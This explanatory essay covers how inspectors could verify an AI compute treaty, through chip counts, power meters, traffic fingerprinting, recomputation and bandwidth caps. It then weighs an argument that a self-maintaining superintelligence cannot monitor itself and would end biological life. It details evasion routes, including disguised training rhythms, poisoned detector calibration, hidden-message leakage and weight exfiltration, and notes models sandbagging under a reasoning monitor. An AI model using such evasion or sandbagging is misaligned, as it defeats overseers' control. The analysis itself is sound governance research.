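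Far less data crosses a data centre's boundary than moves inside it. Each of Nvidia's H100 chips can move about 3.35 terabytes a second to and from its memory, so a site with 100,000 of them can move about 335 petabytes a second. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a site of that size would send its customers at most 40 gigabytes a second, about eight million times less.

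### What an agreement has to establish

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which would have exceeded the limit. Other proposals would ban only runs above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷.

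Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the inspectors' work into finding existing chips, tracking new ones, and making sure that monitored chips are not used for anything forbidden.

### Counting chips

A register of chips needs little data. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and recording their owners and locations at 100 bytes per chip would take about 2 gigabytes. New chips are fairly easy to track because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory those processors need.

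Existing chips are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

The table shows how quickly a hidden site could reach 10²⁴ operations, assuming that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

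| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | What might reveal the site |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Power demand of about 100 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Cooling towers on an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | 4 weeks | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 10 months | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container |
| 16 | 5 years | Almost nothing |

In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) but missed all four smaller ones. Sales records and whistleblowers could help find smaller sites, although these have fewer employees and leave fewer records. If an owner actively hides a site, inspectors cannot rule out that it exists, even if it has 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. This is the most serious gap in the plan, because the other checks work only at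 sites inspectors know about.

Inspectors could start visiting known sites now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as currently deployable, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

### Measuring power

A power meter on a site's supply cable runs continuously and doesn't depend on the operator's software. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange their results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Power use doesn't follow this steady rhythm when chips are answering customers' requests.

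Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that two power readings a second are enough to detect the rhythm of AI training. At 2 bytes per reading, that is about 126 megabytes a year. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings without a large training run.

They also tested eight ways to disguise training. Only drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle worked well. The most effective form of this disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the detection method still caught 87 per cent of these runs, but nearly all the rest would have escaped however long the inspectors watched. In a small experiment, training with this disguise needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result.

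The power data came from simulations, because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real site. They warn that other rhythmic work can cause false alarms, and that an operator could smooth out the rhythm with a battery between the chips and the meter. Inspectors would then need a second meter on the battery or on the chips' side of it.

Tests on real hardware have so far used a single chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and distinguished training, answering requests and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. When they mixed small training updates into ordinary requests, detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during each update raised detection to at least 98 per cent.

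Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a detector that learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the recordings that calibrate the detector come from the operator's own chips. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of these recordings made the detector miss one form of hidden training completely, without any extra alarms that might have warned the inspectors.

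Inspectors can learn much less from power readings about how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that a 16-bit operation on an Nvidia A100 used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the numbers involved. Inspectors have to allow for the higher figure. An operator who achieves the lower one uses 1.09 trillionths of a joule less than that allowance per operation, and a hidden 8-bit operation can use as little as 0.51. Each declared operation can therefore leave enough energy unaccounted for to run about two hidden ones.

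The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42 per cent of the chip's capacity. The chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so hidden 8-bit work using the remaining 58 per cent could reach 0.58 × 2 = 1.16 times the chip's entire 16-bit capacity.

This bound is deliberately pessimistic because it uses the energy needed to multiply zeros, which would not train anything. Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times the capacity. If inspectors can re-run the declared work and observe the chip's operating conditions, the bound falls to 0.059 in the best case. Even then, 6 per cent of the peak capacity of 100,000 H100s would add up to 10²⁴ operations in about two days.

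### Recording and fingerprinting traffic

Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a network tap, which copies all the data passing through a cable, on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. In their worst case, a site with 100,000 chips produces 200 million tokens a second and wraps each one in 200 bytes of formatting. A year's log takes up 1,260 petabytes, slightly more than CERN's archive of LHC data. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. Storing only the tokens would take about a hundredth of the space.

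The operator would not want to share this log with a foreign government, because it contains customers' conversations and trade secrets. Under the proposal, the operator keeps the log and gives the inspectors only cryptographic hashes of it. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short number, here 256 bits. The same record always gives the same number, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different record that matches it. The inspectors cannot reconstruct the log from the hashes, but they would catch the operator if it changed the log later.

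Giving each token its own fingerprint would take up 200 petabytes a year and would not hide the text from inspectors. A model has only about 200,000 possible tokens, so inspectors could calculate the fingerprint of each one in its standard formatting and look up the matches. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time, with one fingerprint for each group. Larger groups also save space, but the operator then has to reproduce more text whenever inspectors ask about one fingerprint.

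Each side also has to trust the equipment. Optical splitters would let the operator see everything the inspectors receive. The device would send data on a fixed schedule and overwrite the data's technical labels with random numbers that both sides help to generate, so that the operator can't hide messages in the timing or the labels. The individual parts exist, but nobody has built the whole device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months.

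The taps do not cover radio signals or a drive that someone carries out of the building. They also reveal nothing about a secretly trained model that stays inside.

### Recomputing a random sample

A fingerprint proves that a record has not changed, but the record could have been false from the start. Inspectors can test the record by re-running some of the declared work. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of a model's weights during training. The developer would later explain how the training had produced the snapshots, and inspectors could repeat a stretch of it to see whether it led from one snapshot to the next. The scheme relied on software built into the chips to save the snapshots accurately.

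Later proposals depend less on the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) keeps the idea of re-running random segments but adds devices outside the chips, with network taps and power sensors as two independent layers of evidence. The design by Cankaya and colleagues needs no processor that both sides trust. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) covers training and everyday use. It divides the work into blocks that several machines can check at the same time, and allows small numerical differences.

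The sampling formula for agents' transcripts gives 3,200 random checks a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator who has falsified one record in a thousand, however large the log is. The same checks have only a 0.3 per cent chance of finding a single false record among a million. If the declared work checks out and would have used nearly all the chips' time, the operator had little time left for anything else.

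Unless inference is exactly reproducible, the check has to allow for small numerical differences, so several slightly different outputs would all pass. An operator can send a hidden message by choosing among them. Cankaya and colleagues put this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second.

### Capping the bandwidth

Finite bandwidth prevents a controller from watching everything, but it can also help the overseer. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes through its cables. This limit holds even if the overseer doesn't understand the traffic or recognise the attack.

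The table shows how long it would take to send out a terabyte of model weights or a 256-bit secret key through each channel. In the slowest channel, an operator could signal by faking hardware failures, at a rate estimated by Cankaya and colleagues.

| Speed of the channel | One terabyte of weights | A 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2 hours | Under a millionth of a second |
| 40 megabits a second | 2 days | 6 millionths of a second |
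| 1 megabit a second | 3 months | 0.3 thousandths of a second |
| 1 kilobit a day | 22 million years | 6 hours |

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic already limits outgoing traffic to protect its models. It also recommends requiring every outgoing message to match an incoming request.

A strict cap would limit a site's ability to serve customers. Sending 200 million tokens a second at 17 bits per token takes 3.4 gigabits a second, even without formatting. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests exploiting the fact that text compresses much better than weights. The most capable model would answer a few short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full response.

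*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also considers limiting the speed of the links between chips. If a large training run had to exchange a 16-bit update for each of Llama's 405 billion weights at every step, each exchange would take 1.8 hours over a gigabit link, and 100,000 steps would take 20 years. The limit would barely slow groups of chips that answer requests separately. However, developers are finding ways to train with less communication, which weakens this check.

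### Which monitor to add

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) offers a theory of when another monitor is useful. Every monitor sorts situations into groups and gives the same reading for everything in a group. Mahran calls this sorting a partition. A new monitor adds information only if it distinguishes two situations that no existing monitor can tell apart.

| What the data centre is doing | Power use | Outgoing traffic |
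|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Regular rhythm | Light |
| Answering permitted requests | Irregular | Heavy |
| Answering forbidden requests | Irregular | Heavy |
| Using a model for secret research | Irregular | Light |
| Nothing | Low | Light |

Inspectors with only a power meter could not tell the three middle rows apart. A second power meter would not help. Measuring traffic would let them distinguish the secret research from the requests, but not the two kinds of request from each other.

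Mahran also considers a channel that the watched party controls, such as the operator's own log. The operator can pass off one situation as another only if every other channel gives the same reading for both. Here, it could record forbidden requests as permitted ones, but if it recorded training as requests, the meter reading would contradict the log. A fingerprinted copy of the requests could expose the first lie because the operator cannot rewrite it, but reading the log more carefully would not. Mahran likewise argues that a log an AI model cannot write adds independent evidence, while asking the model to explain its reasoning in text it already controls does not.

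The result holds only if inspectors compare the channels with each other and the channels outside the operator's control keep giving true readings. The second condition is difficult to meet in a data centre. The operator may be unable to touch the power meter, but it decides what the chips do and can install a battery. It can also tamper with the calibration, so that inspectors misinterpret true readings.

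The theory also doesn't account for how much extra computation a disguise requires. It treats training with a disguised rhythm as just another situation that the meter can't distinguish from answering requests. For a treaty, it matters a great deal whether the disguise adds no computation or nearly doubles the total.

Real monitors are also noisy, whereas Mahran's partitions are exact. If a meter misses 20 per cent of training runs at random, a second identical meter with independent errors would reduce the misses to 4 per cent, even though it adds no new distinctions. Mahran acknowledges that real perception is a matter of degree and leaves open how far the results extend to it.

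Monitoring a channel that a system controls can still be worthwhile, because the system may not be skilled enough to exploit that control. Mahran cites experiments by Li and colleagues in which models deliberately did badly on tests while a monitor read their reasoning and answers. Even when the models knew about the monitor, it approved only 16 to 36 per cent of the attempts that had succeeded in lowering the score. A channel that the system cannot influence is useless if, like a thermometer on the data centre's roof, it reveals nothing relevant. Mahran's result is therefore a good guide to what a perfect deceiver could hide, but it does not rank monitors by their practical value.

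### Smaller training runs and smaller secrets

All these checks become harder as developers learn to get the same results with less computation. Suppose the computation needed for a dangerous ability falls to a third each year. An ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in just over four years, and 16 H100s could perform that many in 18 days. The agreement would then allow developers to build, without monitoring, the kind of system it was meant to prevent.

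Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. This restriction is much harder to check from outside, because a promising idea may need only a few chips to test and a short message to share. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that governments may not be able to tell when they have lost the chance to restrain AI, and recommends acting early. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that it may be very difficult to build checks that highly capable AI could not defeat.

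Even a narrow link can leak something dangerous, because a stolen key or a short set of instructions for a weapon is tiny compared with a model's weights. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a way to check a model's responses for hidden messages, and some attacks that sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token went unnoticed for 250 responses. The paper concludes that such low rates could slow the theft of weights enough but would not stop small secrets from leaking. Traffic into the data centre is another weak point, because Cankaya and colleagues do not limit hidden messages that arrive inside ordinary requests.

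If inspectors cannot resolve their doubts about a known site, the agreement can require the site to shut down. Koopmanschap and Barten note that gathering chips into a few monitored facilities makes it possible to cut power to each one from a single point. Inspectors could then confirm with a simple meter that the chips are off, without knowing what they had been computing. Shutting down a known site does not address hidden sites or secrets that have already left.

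## A superintelligent system that must monitor its own parts

Treaty inspectors monitor a data centre from outside and can have its power cut as a last resort. Nobody could oversee a superintelligent system this way if it ran its own mines, factories and power stations. It would have to monitor itself, and Remmelt Ellen and the systems theorist Forrest Landry argue that no system can do this well enough, even if it starts out with goals people would endorse.

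There is certainly too much to observe in full. A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips contains about 8 × 10¹⁵ transistors, which run at about 1.7 billion cycles a second. Recording whether each transistor was on or off in every cycle would fill all the world's installed storage, as of 2021, in about five milliseconds. Most of that record would be redundant, since the program and its inputs determine what the transistors should do. But nobody can recompute from the program and its inputs where the hardware departed from its design, or what the machine did to its surroundings.

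### The nine steps

Will Petillo set out the argument in nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, with Ellen's help. In brief:

1. No system can fully sense, model or control its surroundings.
2. A machine that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects it cannot foresee.
3. Some of its new or altered parts will therefore favour growth more than it intended.
4. Natural selection favours those parts over parts that serve the original goals.
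5. Holding this selection back takes more control than any system can have.
6. The parts that best serve their own growth gradually replace the others.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The system eventually expands until it has destroyed all biological life.

Remmelt Ellen calls this process substrate-needs convergence. A substrate is the material something is made of. Making computer chips, for example, involves melting silicon at over 1,400 °C and using chemicals that would kill people. The argument applies only to machinery that no longer needs people to maintain it, so it doesn't cover today's chatbots. Landry estimates that the process would take less than 500 years. Ellen sets a low bar for safety, and counts an AI as safe if the conditions it causes let humans survive.

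Petillo aims only to show that the argument is plausible, and does not say whether he believes it. He calls step 7 uncontroversial, but chip factories already operate next to cities because they keep their heat and chemicals inside. Growth alone would be a better reason to worry. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, the futurist Anders Sandberg says that if humanity used 100 times as much energy, the waste heat would warm the Earth by about one degree, whatever the energy's source. At 10 per cent growth a year, energy use would reach that level in 48 years.

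### Why monitoring is supposed to fail

Ellen's summary of Landry's work supports the early steps with four claims about monitoring.

Working out how a single piece of code affects its surroundings takes many other pieces of code. Those pieces have side effects too, and tracking those effects takes still more code. Ellen concludes that a system's internal parts cannot detect and correct all the side effects they cause.

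Ellen says that as a system gains components, the number of possible interactions among them and with the outside world grows at least exponentially. A more capable system would then be worse at monitoring itself, because anything it adds for monitoring must also be monitored.

The system's measurements of a new component lag behind what the component is doing. The system has to inspect the component, translate its effects into some common measure, compare them with its goals, and then make a correction. These steps take many computing cycles, and the component may be running throughout. The system can't pause all its parts during the inspection, because that would also pause the part doing the inspecting.

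A change too small to notice may enter a feedback loop that amplifies it, so Ellen rejects the assumption that microscopic side effects fade into the background noise.

### Watching a part with fewer parts

The claim about numbers is false for many kinds of error. Richard Hamming showed in 1950 how a few extra bits can protect many others. Seven bits of memory can be numbered in binary, from 001 to 111. One check covers every position whose number ends in 1, another covers those with a 1 in the middle, and a third covers those that start with 1. The computer sets three of the seven bits so that each group has an even number of 1s.

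If bit 101 (number five) later flips, the groups for the first and last digits become odd, while the middle group stays even. Writing 1 for each failed check and 0 for the other gives 101, the address of the flipped bit. Each extra check doubles the number of positions the checks can tell apart, so 20 check bits can locate any single flip among a million. Flips sometimes come in pairs, so computers protect memory in much smaller blocks. Servers commonly add 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, enough to correct any one flip and detect any two.

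Checking a calculation can also take much less computation than doing it. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns the usual way takes a trillion multiplications. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to test the answer with about 300 million. The test multiplies the second table by a random column of 0s and 1s, multiplies the first table by the result, and checks that this matches the answer table multiplied by the same random column. A wrong answer passes at most half the time. Repeating the test twenty times with new random columns would let through fewer than one wrong answer in a million, for 0.6 per cent of the original work. On computers that round their results, the test must also allow for small differences, so very small errors could still pass.

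However, Ellen's claim is about all of a component's physical effects, and it is true of those. A chip warms the air around it, and describing what happens to each molecule takes far more information than describing the chip. Similarly, *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation much simpler than an AI model must differ from the model on at least one input. If the two always agreed, the explanation would be a shorter description of the model, contradicting the assumption that none exists. But the theorem does not show that this input matters to anyone, and the paper also shows that simple explanations can closely approximate models that compress well.

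*Human-controllable AI* (2025) warns that tools for monitoring AI may become new "black boxes", making it harder for regulators to judge whether control is working. But if monitors are themselves monitored, the chain can end at a part simple enough to test completely. For example, a circuit that takes three yes-or-no signals and reports the majority has only eight possible inputs, so a technician can try them all.

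### Counting the interactions

Whether interactions grow exponentially depends on what one counts. In the table, the parts form a cubic grid, and each part touches up to six neighbours.

| Parts | Contacts between neighbours | Pairs of parts | Possible groups of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,700 | 500,000 | about 10³⁰¹ |
| 1 million | 3 million | 500 billion | a number with 300,000 digits |
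| 1 billion | 3 billion | 5 × 10¹⁷ | a number with 300 million digits |

A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of parts, so doubling the parts roughly quadruples the pairs. But the number of possible groups is 2ⁿ, which grows exponentially.

The difference matters a great deal if a fixed share of the parts, say one in ten, are monitors. If every pair needs watching, each monitor has 5,000 pairs to watch in a system of 1,000 parts and 5 million in a system of a million parts, so Ellen would be right that growth makes self-monitoring harder. If only neighbours interact, each monitor has about 30 contacts to watch at either size.

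Over short periods, physics limits how many parts can affect one another. Nothing travels faster than light, so in one cycle of a 3-gigahertz chip, a part cannot affect anything more than 10 centimetres away. Cables and radio links connect distant parts, but a builder can count those links and limit what they carry. Over longer periods, an effect can spread from neighbour to neighbour across the whole system, but it has to cross contacts that a monitor could watch.

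Some of those contacts will be unplanned. In 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel reported that repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip could flip bits in neighbouring rows. They found this fault, now known as Rowhammer, in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. It supports Ellen's claim that hardware interacts through pathways its designers overlooked. The effect is also local, so the extra interactions to check were between adjacent rows rather than between every pair of rows.

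Monitoring each interaction separately is not always enough. If four cars reach a crossroads at the same moment and each driver gives way to the car on the right, all four obey the rule and none can move. A monitor that only checked whether each driver obeyed the rule would find nothing wrong. Someone must also check whether traffic is moving, which takes far less information than listing every possible arrangement of cars.

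### Delays and growing errors

How dangerous a delay is depends on how fast the problem grows. During a one-hour delay, a harmful effect that doubles every ten minutes grows 64-fold, while one that doubles daily grows by 3 per cent.

A careful system could slow its growth as well as speed up its inspections. It could test a new component in isolation, then install it on 1 per cent of its machines and wait before going further. Ellen objects that a component may behave differently once it is connected to everything else, so isolated tests may miss problems. This objection is sound, and it is the reason to install the component gradually.

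Petillo contrasts a gas, in which small errors cancel out, with three bodies orbiting each other, where small errors grow exponentially and a simulation soon stops matching reality. He suggests that how detailed an AI's model must be depends on whether the world is more like the gas or the three bodies.

Engineers already keep the James Webb Space Telescope in an unstable orbit of this kind. It orbits a point about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where the combined gravity of the Sun and the Earth makes it orbit the Sun at the same rate as the Earth. A small deviation from its path doubles in a little over two weeks. About every three weeks, the telescope's operators check whether it needs a small push from its thrusters. They could not predict its uncorrected path over a decade, but like the balancing machine's controller, they only have to measure and correct it often enough.

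Chaos also doesn't push effects in any particular direction. The heat from a single chip will eventually change which days it rains in London, but it has no tendency to make London uninhabitable. Side effects add up to a catastrophe only if something pushes them the same way for a long time. In Landry and Ellen's argument, natural selection provides that push, so the four claims about monitoring cannot establish the conclusion without it.

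### What a system cannot know about itself

A theorem by the philosopher Thomas Breuer appears to support Landry more directly. In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995), Breuer proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not they involve chance.

If 10 of a machine's 100 bits form its monitor, the monitor can be in 2¹⁰ states and the whole machine in 2¹⁰⁰, so each monitor state is compatible with 2⁹⁰ machine states on average. However the monitor's 10 bits are interpreted, they cannot show which of those states the machine is in. A larger monitor has the same limit as long as it is only part of the machine and the rest can vary independently.

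The theorem still allows a separate device to measure the whole machine, including its monitor. Two halves of a machine can also inspect each other, although neither half then has a record of the state of both. And a monitor can track summaries, such as the machine's temperature or how many of its parts have stopped working.

A monitor can detect nearly any change to something much larger than itself. A 64-bit checksum, which works like the fingerprints in the treaty proposals, can cover a terabyte of software. If the software is corrupted at random, the checksum has about a 1 in 18 quintillion chance of staying the same. A matching checksum therefore shows that the software is almost certainly the same as it was yesterday, though not what it contains. This is useful only if yesterday's software was right and nobody has a reason to change it.

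### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Error correction is the main reply to Landry and Ellen. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sandberg recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to build a successor to ENIAC, an early electronic computer. People told him a bigger machine would never work because ENIAC's radio valves broke so often. His answer was to replace each component with three and take a majority vote.

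Suppose each component gives a wrong answer with probability *p*, independently of the others. The vote fails if exactly two components are wrong or if all three are, so its failure rate is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

When *p* is one in a thousand, this is about three in a million. More copies reduce it further:

| Copies that vote | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
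| 3 | 1 in 330,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million |
| 7 | 1 in 29 billion |
| 9 | 1 in 8 trillion |

Voting helps only if each component is right more than half the time. If each is wrong 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among three is wrong about 65 per cent of the time.

The circuit that counts the votes can fail too, so von Neumann also considered unreliable voters. Picture a thick bundle of wires that all carry the same yes-or-no signal through many stages. At each stage, every wire takes the majority of three wires chosen at random from the stage before, and 1 per cent of these votes go wrong. If a share *x* of the wires is wrong at one stage, the share at the next is

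0.01 + 0.98 × (3*x*² − 2*x*³).

With voting, the share of wires that are wrong settles at about 1.03 per cent, however many stages there are. If each wire simply copied the one before it with the same error rate, 43 per cent would be wrong after 100 stages. Voting therefore keeps small errors from accumulating, even though the parts are equally unreliable, as long as each voter errs less than one time in six.

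Sandberg suspects that AI has a similar threshold. Once individual AI systems are reliable enough, combining them could make the whole far more reliable, including when some of them monitor others. He doesn't know where the threshold is, but thinks AI might cross it within a few years.

All this assumes that the components make independent mistakes. If 1 per cent of faults affect every copy at once, and *p* is one in a thousand, the failure rate can't fall below one in 100,000, no matter how many copies vote. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processors turned out to have a design flaw that made them divide certain numbers wrongly, so three Pentiums checking one another on those divisions would all have given the same wrong answer.

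Separate designs prevent shared failures less than one might expect. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the same program independently, then ran the programs on a million test cases. At least two programs failed together in more than 1,200 cases, far more than if their failures had been independent. Different programmers had found the same parts of the problem hard. Copies of one AI model may also all make the same mistake, as the agent fleet's two transcript filters did.

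Voting can also work when some parts send false messages. In 1982, Leslie Lamport and two colleagues showed that a group can still agree on a decision if fewer than a third of its members do this, so ten computers can tolerate three faulty ones but not four. This protects a system against a few corrupted parts, but not against a tendency that most of its parts share.

### Chips that pass their own tests

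Large computer fleets show how well error correction works in practice. Some of their processors give wrong answers without any warning, a problem known as silent data corruption. Engineers had long assumed that a faulty processor would crash or report an error.

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes a processor at Meta that calculated 1.1 to the power of 53, rounded down, as 0 instead of 156. The software was using the result as a file size, so it treated the file as empty and left its data out. Meta later tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of processors with faults of this kind. A study of more than a million processors at Alibaba found a rate of about 3.6 in 10,000.

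*Cores that don't count*, published by Google engineers the same year, reports a stranger fault. One processor core made an error when it encrypted data and a matching error when it decrypted them, so the original text came back intact if the same core did both jobs. Decrypting the data on any other machine produced gibberish. The core could not have found the fault by checking its own work, but a check on a healthy core would have exposed it at once.

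AI training has the same problem. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 chips, Meta recorded six unexpected interruptions caused by silent data corruption. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about two every three days. These figures count only the faults Meta noticed, and silent corruption can go unnoticed.

These reports confirm that errors get past the checks built into hardware, and that a small error can have much larger effects. They don't show errors building up until the fleet fails. Operators find faulty processors by comparing machines with each other, then take those processors out of service. The training run also finished and produced a working model.

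### When nobody can define an error

Ellen accepts that computers can correct flipped bits, but argues that each higher level of a system needs a new kind of correction. Redundant copies reveal a flipped bit. Checksums reveal a damaged message on a network, but not a malicious program that arrived intact. Antivirus software detects some malicious programs, but not an unwanted habit that a neural network has learned. At each higher level, there are more possible causes of error, and it is less clear what should count as an error.

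Someone can recognize a flipped bit as an error if they know what the bit was before. But a system that learns is supposed to change, so a difference from an earlier version might be a fault or an improvement. Keeping a perfect copy of the original goals would only partly solve the problem, because the parts that interpret those goals would still be changing.

Some faults at this level also appear to be extremely hard to find. Cryptographers have proved that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, even with full access to the model's weights. The proof assumes a skilled saboteur, so it doesn't show that learning or natural selection would produce such a backdoor by accident.

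Some errors also remain easy to define for the system as a whole. Landry and Ellen predict an enormous physical harm, in which machines spread until people cannot survive. To prevent this, someone can set limits on the total power the machines use and the land they cover, and a minimum for the oxygen left in the air. Measuring these takes very few bits, and a monitor can detect that power use is rising without knowing which component is responsible.

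Ellen answers that such measurements are misleading because people depend on countless other conditions that nobody thinks to measure. That is a reason to monitor human health as well as temperature, though some harms appear only after years of exposure. A more serious difficulty is that the system has to act on the readings. If its goals have drifted, it may detect that it is exceeding the limit on power and carry on, which better sensors would not prevent.

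### The unproved step

Petillo's readers mostly agreed that step 5 was the crux. Petillo writes that proving it is "beyond the scope" of his post. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen did not provide one, replying that the reasoning used an unfamiliar formal language and that there was no point in presenting it until people understood the argument in outline. Ellen has said elsewhere that he now uses the term "formal reasoning" instead of "proof".

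A simple model shows what step 5 would have to establish. Suppose growth-seeking parts make 10 per cent more copies of themselves in each generation than ordinary parts do, and the system finds and removes a share *c* of them. The ratio of growth-seeking parts to ordinary ones is then multiplied by 1.1 × (1 − *c*) per generation, so it shrinks if *c* is above about 9.1 per cent.

If one ordinary part in a million turns into a growth-seeking one each generation and the system removes half of the growth-seeking parts, their number levels off at about two per million. If it removes only 5 per cent, they equal the ordinary parts in number after about 240 generations. In this model, step 5 means that no system can keep *c* high enough. That might be true, but it doesn't follow from *c* being below 100 per cent.

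Ellen's good reply is that correction itself favours whatever escapes it. Suppose that one growth-seeking part in a thousand is invisible to the system's checks. New invisible parts then arise at a rate of only one in a billion, but nothing removes them, and they match the ordinary parts in number after about 190 generations. Without any checks, growth-seeking parts would have taken about 120 generations, so checks that catch 99.9 per cent of them delay this by only about 70.

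To avoid this, the system needs a check that gets more sensitive as the hidden parts multiply. Measuring electricity could work, because a billion copies of a part use a lot of it, however well the part disguises its purpose. The system could also make sure that parts cannot copy themselves, by letting only a few closely watched factories produce them from designs it has verified. Selection could still act indirectly, because the factories would make more of the parts that seemed to perform well, including some that didn't. But this would be much slower and more visible than the process in the model.

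Other formal work treats the danger as measurable. EleutherAI's *Dynamical Models of AI Governability* includes poorly observed "greedy" patterns that expand their influence until they dominate a system. Such a model can help identify the conditions under which these patterns take over, which would be more useful to a designer than the claim that they always do.

One commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* accepted that some error is nearly inevitable but denied that small errors must compound until a system fails. The commenter wrote that people run many complicated systems with very low failure rates, and that a more intelligent system should be better at building backups. Defenders of the argument cited the Boeing 737 Max in reply. Two fatal crashes had led to closer scrutiny of the aircraft, but a panel still blew out of one in flight in January 2024 because workers had not refitted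 its bolts. The case shows that tighter control can miss something important. But the crew landed safely, and flying remains extremely safe, so the case is weak evidence that errors in complicated systems grow without limit.

Another critic pointed out that semiconductor factories detect and correct their failures before these build up and kill everyone inside. Ellen answered that the factories depend on living workers, who leave if conditions become too dangerous. A fully automated economy would lose that restraint. This difference makes the safety record of human industry weaker evidence about autonomous machines than it might seem, but it does not show that the remaining restraints would be too weak.

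Petillo compares growth-seeking parts to cancer, which sometimes escapes the immune system. The comparison can also count against the argument, because in large animals better control has kept up with the larger number of cells. The epidemiologist Richard Peto noted in the 1970s that large animals do not get far more cancer than small ones, as they would if every cell carried the same risk. Elephants, for example, have about 20 copies of a gene that helps stop damaged cells from multiplying, while humans have one. However, elephants acquired this protection because many generations of elephants with worse protection died, and a single planet-wide AI could not learn that way.

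A third commenter suspected that the argument relies on infinite time, in which everything possible eventually happens. Petillo denied this. Even over infinite time, disaster isn't certain if the risk falls fast enough. If the risk is 0.1 per cent in the first year and then falls by 1 per cent of its value each year, the chance of surviving forever is about 90 per cent. Landry and Ellen would answer that the risk rises as the system grows, and that claim again depends on step 5.

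### The hashiness model

The most serious attempt to turn the argument into mathematics is the "hashiness" model. *AI Safety Camp 10*, a list of research projects seeking members, says that Landry devised the model and Sandberg was working to put it into mathematical notation. Sandberg proposed representing the AI and the system that keeps it aligned as two functions, each of which turns one string of 0s and 1s into another. The functions differ in complexity and in hashiness, which is how thoroughly they mix their input. The aim is to find out when the aligning function can keep the AI's function producing a desired output.

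Hashiness is very low in a thermostat-controlled heater, where a small change in the setting makes a small change in the temperature, and very high in a cryptographic hash function, where changing one input bit changes about half of the output bits. To get a particular kind of output from such a hash function, a controller can do no better than try inputs at random. If half of all outputs are safe, it needs two attempts on average. If one in a million is safe, it needs a million, and if only one in 2¹⁰⁰ is, it will never finish in practice. If an input that it can't observe changes afterwards, it has to start again.

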